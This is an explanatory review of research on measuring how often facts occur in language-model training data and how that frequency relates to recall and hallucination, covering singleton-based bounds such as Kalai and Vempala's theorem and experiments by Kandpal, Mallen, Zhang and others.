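The links come from three sources. Wikipedia's hyperlinks are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention of an entity in an article. Entity-linking software adds more by comparing the text around a name with descriptions of the candidates, which helps distinguish the club from the city. Coreference software groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so "the team" gets the same number as "Buffalo Bills". The researchers ran these programs on whole articles before cutting them into chunks, so "Allen" in a later chunk is still linked to the right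 person.

The researchers compared entity linking with string searches for 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each retrieved chunk really mentioned the entity. Linking found more correct chunks than the string searches for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the search. At least 97% of the chunks it found were correct, however many the researchers retrieved for each entity. That share fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the standard name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included every known alias.

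Adding aliases did more harm than good because short names such as "Buffalo" match too many other things. The comparison is weaker evidence of how many mentions each method misses. For frequent entities, the judge saw only 100 sampled chunks per method, so a method that found thousands more correct chunks would get no credit for them. Removing coreference made little difference, but the test may understate the benefit of coreference, since the judge often could not tell from a single chunk whom "he" referred to.

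Entity linking takes a lot of computation. Annotating Wikipedia took five days on eight H100 graphics processors, a type common in AI training. OLMo 2's training data is about 1,280 times larger, so annotating it at the same rate would take more than 17 years. Most of the web also lacks Wikipedia's hyperlinks, although the entity-linking software worked fairly well without them.

### Facts that models learn and forget

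Gottesman and colleagues knew which chunks the model processed at each step of training, so they could track individual facts. They tested their largest model, with a billion weights, every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure entities. For each interval between tests, they counted the chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer. A fact counted as *learned* if the model failed on it at the start of the interval and succeeded at the end, and as *forgotten* if the reverse happened.

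Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 chunks, yet it learned 8% of those that appeared in one to ten. Part of the forgetting is expected, since a model can only forget facts it could once recall, and it could recall more of the frequent ones. Some of it may also be noise, because an uncertain model can get the same question right on one test and wrong on the next. Even so, a count of past appearances cannot establish that the finished model can still recall the fact.

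The model learned different kinds of facts at different times. It learned most about people's religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and most about countries in the next 20,000 steps.

Whether a mention is explicit may matter too. Among facts in more than ten chunks, those the model answered correctly had a slightly higher share of training steps in which the text named both entities explicitly, instead of using a pronoun or description. The gap was wider for facts in more than 1,000 chunks. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing whether the wording causes the difference by replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones. If it does, a good count would have to give "Josh Allen" more weight than "he" for the same person.

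These models are much weaker than current ones. The best of them answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, so the exact rates of learning and forgetting may not apply to a large model.

### Estimating frequency from the model's weights

Outsiders usually have no training data to search, but frequent facts may leave traces in a model's hidden states. Merullo and colleagues looked for such traces in *linear representations*. Consider the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let **s** be the hidden state at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer of the model, and **o** the final hidden state, from which the model produces "trumpet". The model's calculation between the two is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close:

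**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

The same matrix *W* and vector **b** must work for every musician and instrument. The researchers estimated them from eight examples of each relation by measuring how small changes in **s** alter **o** and averaging the results. They then used the formula to edit the hidden states of other subjects, for example to make the model predict that Davis plays the guitar. The share of edits that worked is the relation's *causality* score.

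They calculated this causality score for relations such as a country's largest city and a company's chief executive, in two OLMo models and an older open model, GPT-J. They also counted how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. In the OLMo models, a relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality score at *r* = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Counts of the subject or the object alone correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59 respectively.

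Causality tended to exceed 0.9 once a relation's pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

The correlation concerns averages over whole relations, so it does not show whether a model has stored a particular fact. A model can also answer correctly without a linear representation. After seeing five examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the relation's causality was only 44% and stars co-occurred with their constellations only about 21 times on average.

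Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model (a regression) to estimate how often a term appears in the training data from how well the linear formula works. For relations the regression had not seen, about 70% of its estimates of an object's frequency were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, so a typical estimate was about eight times too high or too low. When the regression used only the language model's word probabilities and accuracy, a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 67.

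The regression was trained on OLMo and applied to GPT-J without using GPT-J's counts, to imitate a model whose training data is secret. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true frequency for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency. When it was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

The regression's individual estimates could be far off. It estimated that "Australia" appeared 2,986,989 times, close to the true count of 3,582,602. But for "Princess Diana", which appeared 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the researchers used Prince William as her son and 131 when they used Prince Harry. The two estimates should have been the same because both were for the same name in the same data.

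The method is weakest at estimating how often a subject and object appear together, which is the count that exposure labels require. On that task, the regression did little better than guessing the average. It also needs the model's hidden states, so it does not work for a model that users can reach only through a web service.

### Which models allow counting

Liu distinguishes *fully open* models, whose developers publish both the weights and the training data, from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish only the weights, and *proprietary* models, whose developers publish neither. Outsiders can count how often a fact appears in the training data only for fully open models.

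Ai2 is the main supplier of fully open models. In November 2025 it released *Olmo 3*, including the training data for a 32-billion-weight model. A year later it released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with the training data and intermediate versions of all five (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*). Older choices include Pythia, SmolLM and some of NVIDIA's models. But infini-gram's public list of indexes ends with the OLMo 2 generation, so researchers who want to count phrases for newer models may have to build the index themselves. Liu puts modern open pretraining sets at 3 to 15 trillion tokens, so at seven bytes per token an index would take 21 to 105 terabytes.

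Counting co-occurrences within the sequences used in training takes more work, because an ordinary index does not reflect how training divides the text. Merullo and colleagues rebuilt OLMo's training sequences and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. For the finished model, counting within whole documents gave very similar results, with slight overcounting. Searching the rebuilt sequences is therefore worthwhile mainly for studies of how knowledge develops during training.

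Fully open models also know less than the best closed ones. Pan and colleagues asked 32 models about obscure facts on which sources disagree. Olmo 3.1 32B answered wrongly or gave none of the documented answers on 24.3% of the questions, compared with 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results from models whose training data can be searched for counts may therefore not apply to the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models store most facts and fail mainly at recall.

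### What the counts leave out

Even when all the training data is published, the number of documents containing a fact may differ from how often the model trained on it. *Dolma 3*, a summary of how Ai2 prepared the data for Olmo 3, describes a pipeline that removes duplicate documents and then deliberately repeats high-quality ones. Counting each document once would understate exposure to facts in the repeated documents. It would also understate exposure when a model trains on its whole dataset several times. Some of Gottesman and colleagues' models trained on Wikipedia six times, so a fact that appears in ten chunks came up 60 times in training.

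Some developers now add *synthetic text*, written by another language model, to the pretraining data. According to Liu, this includes rephrased documents and text that passes on the other model's knowledge. If a developer adds five rewrites of a page, a count of the original pages includes a fact from that page only once, although the model saw it in six wordings. The missing versions may matter a great deal, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording made facts easy to recall. A search of the finished training set would include the rewrites, but an exact phrase from the original might match none of them.

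Later training stages are small but can be important. OLMo 2 32B trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in its middle stage and 1.6 billion in post-training. When Liu and his colleagues traced phrases from 98 conversations with OLMo models back to the training data, 2.4% of the documents they retrieved came from post-training, which supplied only about 0.03% of the tokens. These matches show shared wording, not where the model learned a fact, but they suggest that an index of pretraining data alone misses text that is unusually similar to the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on answers it has just produced, which a published dataset may not contain.

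In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", and it can learn facts that its training text never states. If the student trains on documents the teacher generates, a search can include them. But a student can also learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. If a passage breaks off before naming Allen's club, the student can still learn it from the high probability the teacher assigns to "Buffalo". A search of the student's training text could then return zero for that fact.

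## Why rare facts are linked to invented answers

Searching the training data can show how often a fact appears, but it cannot list the facts that are missing. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing by counting *singletons*, the facts that appear exactly once (some papers call them monofacts). A theorem about hallucination relies on this estimate. The theorem does not imply that a model doesn't know the facts it saw only once, though readers often interpret it that way.

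### Estimating what the data leave out

*Good–Turing estimation* uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues trace the method to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose ten documents, picked at random from a large body of text, each state one person's birthday. Five are about Albert Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 3/10, so the chance that an eleventh document is about someone new is about 30%.

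We can see why this works by setting aside each document in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for the seven documents about Einstein and Curie but not for the other three, so in three of the ten trials the document set aside is about someone new.

If a fact has probability *p* of appearing in any one document, it is missing from all *n* documents with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected share of future documents with unseen facts is therefore the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all facts. The expected singleton rate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums are nearly equal because their terms are almost the same for rare facts and close to zero for common ones.

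Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses an error bound that puts the estimate, with 95% confidence, within about 6 percentage points of the truth for 10,000 documents and about 0.6 points for a million.

The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of documents, not the number of people. Three of the five people in the example are singletons, but the rate is 30% rather than 60% because there are ten documents.

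The documents must also be independent samples, which finished training sets are not. If a developer trained on the ten documents twice, everyone would appear at least twice and the singleton rate would fall to zero, even though the model had seen no new birthdays. If the developer kept one document per person, all five people would be singletons and the rate would rise to 100%. Developers remove duplicates and repeat selected documents, so a count from the finished training set can give a badly wrong estimate of what the set is missing.

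### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

Good–Turing estimation describes a body of text. Kalai and Vempala used it to prove something about models trained on that text. They consider *factoids*, plausible pieces of information that may be true or false, such as a claim about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. The theorem assumes the following:

- The facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them gives no clue to the others. This excludes arithmetic, because a model can learn its rules.
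- False factoids vastly outnumber true ones.
- No unseen factoid stands out. Given the training data, each is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. A weaker version allows some variation but still bounds the probability of any single unseen fact.
- The training documents are independent samples that contain no falsehoods and at most one factoid each.

The model writes freely, without a question to answer, and its hallucination rate is the share of its output that consists of false factoids.

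The bound also depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. To define calibration for a text generator, Kalai and Vempala group factoids by how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group matches the group's share of real text. *Miscalibration* measures the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1.

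For *n* training documents, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√*n*

The proof has three main steps:

1. By Good–Turing estimation, the singleton rate is close to the share of real text taken up by facts missing from the training data.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen factoids about that much probability in total. A group that mixes seen and unseen factoids could shift some probability towards the seen ones, but the unseen ones are so numerous that the shift is tiny.
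3. Almost all unseen factoids are false, and the model has no way to pick out the exceptions. Nearly all the probability it gives to unseen factoids therefore goes to hallucinations.

If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model that writes such posts can be expected to invent about half of them. References to books and articles are different because most appear in several places, such as catalogues and the authors' own web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Invented references are still among the best-known hallucinations, so they need another explanation, such as the model's limited capacity to store information.

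This version of the theorem works poorly for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term of the bound subtracts 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. Even with a singleton rate of 80%, the bound would not guarantee that the model hallucinates.

### From judging answers to generating them

The 2025 version of the argument applies much better to birthdays. It also covers questions, as well as training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid and are drawn as often as they occur in real text. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

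Any language model can do this task. Let |*E*| be the number of possible errors and |*V*| the number of valid statements. The model accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. Both kinds of misjudgement imply errors when the model generates text:

- Suppose the model accepts 10% of the errors. It generates each of them with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than 10% of its output.
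- Suppose it rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text. If it is calibrated, rejected statements also make up 10% of its output. Valid ones can account for only a little of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest must be errors.

In this example the model misjudges 10% of the test statements, since each half of the test has a 10% error rate. But the two kinds of generated error add up to about 20% of its output. In general:

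generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of its own output that the model accepts and the share of real text that it accepts. A small δ is a much weaker form of calibration than the 2023 theorem uses, and anyone with the model's probabilities can estimate δ from samples. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the training text.

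In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. These results fit this account, although neither theorem is about calibration on multiple-choice questions.

#### The birthday example

To obtain a bound for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training data contain *N* examples, each giving either the correct answer or "I don't know", and only real answers count towards singletons. If every question has at least *m* possible wrong answers, then with at least 99% probability:

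error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula lowers that minimum to about 18% with 100 million examples and perfect calibration, because it subtracts 0.5 percentage points for wrong answers and 1.5 for sample size. With one million examples, the sample-size term alone subtracts 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%.

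Kalai and colleagues also proved that this minimum cannot be raised much, because a calibrated model's error rate can be close to the singleton rate. With 100 million examples, such a model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% or lower.

The phrase "20% of birthday facts" can be misread, because the definition divides the number of singletons by the number of training examples, as in the ten documents above. The error rate also weights each question by how often it occurs in the training data, so questions about Einstein count for far more than questions about a person with one obituary. A test with one question per person could give a very different result.

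Kalai and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* in 2026.

### Singletons are not the unknown facts

A hypothetical model has memorised every birthday in its training data, including the singletons, and guesses a random date for anyone else. By Good–Turing estimation, the share of questions on which it must guess is close to the singleton rate, and only one in 365 of its guesses is right. It therefore hallucinates at almost exactly the rate in the theorem, even though it answers every singleton correctly. Kalai and Vempala used a similar memorising model to show that their bound could not be much higher.

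In the ten-document example, a developer who labelled the three singletons "abstain" because of their low exposure would train the model to withhold three birthdays it can state correctly. The labels would not cover the people whose birthdays it makes up, because those people do not appear in the data. Real models do fail to retain some singletons, but only experiments can show how often, since the theorem covers the total rate and not individual facts. The smallest OLMo 2 model correctly answers many questions about entities named only once, which suggests that it retains a non-negligible share of singletons.

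The theorem might be more useful for whole categories of facts. Kalai and Vempala extended it to cover several types of fact, each with its own singleton rate and minimum. A developer could compare these rates, for example for birthdays and capital cities, to decide which kinds of question need the most caution. The rates would have to come from an independent sample of text, taken before any documents are removed or repeated.

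A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, because such answers are much rarer in real text. If the singleton rate is 20% and a model abstains on every question it has not seen, δ also rises to about 20 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum falls to roughly zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

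### Controlling the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets with different singleton rates. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a *Pareto distribution*, which gives a few facts very many copies and most facts few, and then sampled from those copies. They varied the singleton rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

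Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model then generated 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

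The singleton rate therefore overstated the hallucination rate by about a factor of two. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Even when every training record was a singleton, about half of the generated records were true, which is further evidence against treating singletons as unknown.

Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of the relationship, not the exact formula, because the relationship's strength varied too much between models and datasets. Their result has a second possible explanation. With a fixed number of training records, more repetition means fewer different facts to learn, and fewer chances for a bigram model to combine parts of two films by mistake. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the share of facts left unseen.

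They also fine-tuned four older language models, two each from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates led to faster learning, fewer hallucinations and better recall. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study, which tests their theorem.

#### Repeating some of the examples

The bound suggests that making the model less calibrated can also reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating some of the training examples. They measured the singleton rate on the original sample, so the repetition didn't change it. In the bigram models, repeating about 6% of the records once halved hallucination in some cases. Repeating every record once had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

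For T5-small, they used biographies with a singleton rate of 27.65% and repeated 5% of them ten times in the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. But the best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model:

| Effect on hallucination | Repeated early | Repeated late | Repeated at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, T5-large | Little or none | Fell | Little or none |
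| GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large | Fell by 8–10% | Rose | Little or none |

GPT-2 is more similar to today's chatbots because, like them, it generates text with a single network that reads from left to right. The 40% reduction is therefore a poor guide to how repetition would affect those chatbots.

The way hallucination was measured also limits what the result means for abstention. Miao and Kearns measured it in free writing, where the model chooses whom to write about. They suggest that repetition makes the model more likely to choose facts it is confident about over uncertain ones. That effect may not help when a user asks for a particular person's birthday, because the user has already chosen the fact.

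On prompts that asked for specific details, T5-small's error rate fell slightly after the repetition began and then stayed level, whereas with ordinary training it kept falling. Repetition thus made the model invent less in free writing but limited further gains in recall. It could also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random and propose repeating singletons instead, which they call "precisely the facts most vulnerable to hallucination". This claim is a reasonable hypothesis about how models learn, but the theorem does not imply it, because the theorem would hold even if the model had memorised every singleton.

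### Disputes over the assumptions

Kalai and Vempala raise some of the objections themselves. Real facts overlap, since a report of someone's lunch at a restaurant also implies that the person has eaten there. Many facts are also partly predictable. If a person eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and may guess unseen lunches correctly. They also acknowledge that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower when documents contain several facts, in which case their bound would not apply.

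The 2025 version removes some of these limits by adding questions and a weaker form of calibration, but it introduces others. It assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic and argue that real error rates should be even higher. That is plausible for questions unlike any in the training data, but if users mostly ask about famous people, the error rate could be lower.

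Kalai and Vempala argue that even in a training set drawn from much of the web, unremarkable facts, such as details in the minutes of public meetings, often appear in only one place. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once also stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

#### Hallucination without unseen facts

Guo and Li (2026) raise a broader challenge in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They consider a model that has seen every fact it needs, may decline to answer, and only has to accept the facts it has seen and reject everything else. Missing knowledge cannot cause errors in this setting, but they prove that a model with limited memory will still accept some false statements with high confidence.

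Their theorem gives the minimum number of bits a model must store per fact when the facts are random and falsehoods vastly outnumber them. If the model accepts every true fact and a share ε of the false statements, that minimum is log₂(1/ε) bits. It is 6.6 bits when ε is 1% and 10 bits when ε is 0.1%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Even a small ε can matter. For birthdays, an ε of 1% means accepting between three and four wrong dates per person.

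A model needs less memory if it refuses to answer more often. If it may reject 10% of the true facts, keeping ε at 1% takes only 5.5 bits per fact, and if it rejects everything, it needs to store nothing. But with the kind of scoring that pretraining uses, the best use of limited memory is to give every true fact high confidence and some false statements exactly the same confidence. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on invented identity numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs).

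Kalai and Vempala could reply that their bound is a minimum from one cause, and that they named limited capacity as another. The 2025 paper has a separate result for models that are too weak for a task. Its example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", however often both sentences appeared in its training data.

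The disagreement is sharper over abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In Guo and Li's setting, the model gives some false statements the same confidence as true ones, so any confidence threshold high enough to block those false statements would also block true ones.

How much this matters depends on how much memory a model has for arbitrary facts. Modern models have billions of weights, but Guo and Li argue that training uses most of that capacity for language and reasoning, which improve predictions far more than memorizing any one birthday does. If they are right, "answer" would not be a safe label for every fact in the training data even if the singleton rate were zero. Fine-tuning on such facts should help by giving them more of the model's memory, and search should help by removing the need to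 store them.

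## How well counts predict what a model gets wrong

Language models answer questions more accurately, on average, when the facts appear often in their training data, as one would expect if their memory is limited. But to assign an exposure label, a developer has to predict whether a particular model will get a particular question wrong, and a pattern that is clear across thousands of questions may help little with any single one.

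### Accuracy rises with frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a model had seen a fact by counting the training documents that mention both of its entities, such as Dante and Florence for Dante's birthplace. They did this for thousands of questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Linking the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The largest model they tested, the open model BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when ten training documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

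Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. But reading an answer off a page is a different task from recalling it, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained one model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web text, and a second after removing every document that matched a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because both did badly.

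The co-occurrence counts were rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Co-occurrence was still a better measure than the frequency of a single name. Accuracy also rose with the count of the subject alone or the answer alone, but neither count correlated with accuracy among questions with fewer than five co-occurrences. A common name seems to help mainly because facts about it also tend to be common.

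Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their counts in five text collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data can therefore use counts from a public collection instead, at least for ordinary trivia.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found the same pattern with a proxy that is easier to obtain. They built PopQA, which has 14,000 questions about 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, and measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They chose a measure that does not require the answer because a system answering a new question has only the subject and the relation. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. For GPT-NeoX, an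 open model with 20 billion weights, the figures were 25% and 16%. GPT-3's advantage over this smaller model thus came mostly from popular subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated such a trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights to match people on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. Newer models have done far better than this forecast implied. For example, Kimi K3, an open model with more than a trillion weights, failed on only 2.4% of Pan and colleagues' questions about disputed facts, although each question has at least two acceptable answers. Frequency still matters, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge. But a count that meant probable failure in 2022 may not mean it for a current model, so a developer would have to set a new cut-off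 for each model.

### Popularity as a rule for when to search

Mallen and colleagues based a decision rule on popularity. When they gave GPT-3 a Wikipedia passage along with each question, its accuracy rose overall, but on 10% of the questions its answer changed from right to wrong. For those questions, the search had returned a passage containing the answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

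They therefore searched only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold. For each relation, they chose the threshold that gave the most correct answers on a practice set. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3% higher than any method that treated all questions alike. It also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) refines the rule by adding the relation's frequency, because models can remember popular relations even for less common subjects.

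This rule's success does not show that popularity could be used to decide when to abstain. The thresholds came from the model's own right and wrong answers, so the method is partly behavioural. The rule is also used only to decide when to search. A needless search does less harm than a needless refusal, because it takes some time and occasionally leads to a wrong answer, while the refusal always withholds a correct one.

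### From an average to a single answer

The BLOOM figures show that average accuracy can rise steeply with document count even when the count is a weak predictor of which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose half of the questions in a set have ten matching documents each and the other half have 10,000, and the model answers 25% of the first half and 55% of the second correctly. If a developer labels the rare half "abstain" and the frequent half "answer", 25% of the "abstain" labels will fall on questions the model gets right, and 45% of the "answer" labels will fall on questions it gets wrong. Used to rank wrong answers above right ones, the count has an AUC of only 0.66. Even this example makes the count look more predictive than it would if the set included questions between the two extremes.

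Mallen and colleagues measured how a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) correlated with whether the model answered each question correctly. The correlation was roughly 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, and 0.4 for GPT-3, which means popularity accounts for about 16% of the variation in GPT-3's correctness. The correlation was lower for relations whose answers can be guessed. A model can often infer a country from a name, and when asked for a colour, models often gave the most common answer, such as red.

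#### Counts against the model's own confidence

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, directly tested whether counts can identify wrong answers. They used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models and built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of training data, leaving out the books for copyright reasons. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. Each CoQA question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so it tests reading more than memory.

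The researchers split each question into overlapping sequences of one to five tokens and averaged their counts in the training data. For example, a question about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto* gave the sequence "on Feb 21" from the publication date. They also had GPT-4o pick out key phrases, such as "Communist Manifesto", and counted those. They did the same counts for the model's whole answer and for short sequences within it. A second set of scores measured how predictable the wording was by comparing the count of each sequence with the count of the same sequence without its last token.

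They compared all of these with a simple measure of the model's confidence, the answer's *log-probability*, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not exactly match a reference answer or, under a looser scoring method, if it shared too few words with one.

On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the question counts reached an AUC of only about 0.6, and on CoQA they showed no measurable relationship with correctness. The answer's log-probability consistently predicted correctness better than the counts did, and it requires no search of the training data.

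On TriviaQA, the questions answered wrongly had a different average three-token score from the others, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. The difference was real but of little practical use, because the two groups' scores overlapped so much that a single question's score was a poor predictor of whether its answer was right.

Higher answer counts went with correct answers only below a certain frequency. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or formulaic text. On CoQA, answer frequency was a strong predictor of correctness under exact matching but a much weaker one under the looser scoring, so part of the effect may come from which answers happen to match a reference word for word.

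#### Adding counts to confidence

Weak evidence can still help if it catches errors that confidence misses. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, first with the answer's log-probability alone and then with counts added. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. One kind of classifier was a small decision tree, which applies up to three yes-or-no tests in turn. These are the results for the larger model under exact matching, as percentages of answers classified correctly, with the standard deviation over five runs:

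| Question set | Log-probability, one threshold | Log-probability, decision tree | With raw counts added, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2 ± 1.8 | 77.3 ± 2.6 | 78.1 ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2 ± 12.6 | 58.8 ± 7.6 | 72.7 ± 5.7 |
| CoQA | 69.7 ± 1.2 | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 72.8 ± 1.0 |

Adding counts to the tree raised its score by 0.8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on CoQA. The gain on NQ-Open was 13.9 points, but the tree without counts was a weak baseline there. It scored lower than a single threshold, although a tree can apply a single threshold itself. It had probably overfitted a small training set. The tree with counts beat the threshold by 8.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the threshold's score. The published averages are consistent with a test set of only about 33 questions per run.

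The gain did not appear consistently in other versions of the NQ-Open test. The same kind of tree scored 55.2%, below both baselines, when it used the predictability scores instead of raw counts. With the smaller model and the looser scoring, adding raw counts lowered the tree's score from 60.2% to 55.1%.

The fuller classifiers received the log-probability of the question as well as the counts, so the counts may not explain all of the gains. Some of the errors they caught were also failures to answer rather than false answers. For example, when asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model repeated the label that opens each question in its prompt. One tree used the predictability score to isolate a cluster of such outputs, which a developer could remove with a simple filter.

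These tests measured how familiar the wording was, not how often the fact appeared. Zhang and colleagues counted how often "Communist Manifesto" appears, but not how often it appears with Marx and Engels. A developer preparing labels usually has the correct answer and can count how often it appears with the subject of the question, which should predict errors better. When a user asks a new question, the system has no reference answer, so it can count only the question's wording or its own proposed answer. Each classification also depended on one answer that the model sampled partly at random, which limits how well any score could predict errors.

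### What a zero count means

The best-known evidence on frequency does not cover facts with no matching documents, for which "abstain" seems the natural label. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought the most likely explanation was a failure of the entity-linking software.

Counts of zero are common when a search depends on exact wording. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 41% of the key phrases from TriviaQA and 55% of those from NQ-Open never appeared in the training text. One of them was "ubuntu project founder". Ubuntu is a widely used operating system, so a web collection of 1.3 trillion tokens almost certainly names its founder, but evidently in other words.

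#### Removing text from part of training

Researchers can get a more reliable zero count by deleting text and training the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with two OLMo 2 models, which have 1 and 7 billion weights. They selected facts that a model first got right at some point early in training and kept getting right for some time afterwards. For each such point, they went back to an earlier saved version of the model, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. They then tested whether the model still picked the correct answer from a list, such as Paris for the capital of France. Their baseline always chose the most common answer for the relation.

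The researchers first replaced every document that named both the subject and the object of a selected fact, 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline. They then replaced every document that named either one, 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, and this completely suppressed learning of the selected facts. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the larger replacement had not simply damaged the model. In a reverse experiment, they moved documents that named both the subject and the object earlier in training. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them.

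The deletions covered only 150 or 500 training steps. The models had already trained on text that may have stated the same facts, so the remaining accuracy does not prove that a model can learn a fact without seeing it. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that a model might also connect two entities through a chain of documents, none of which names both.

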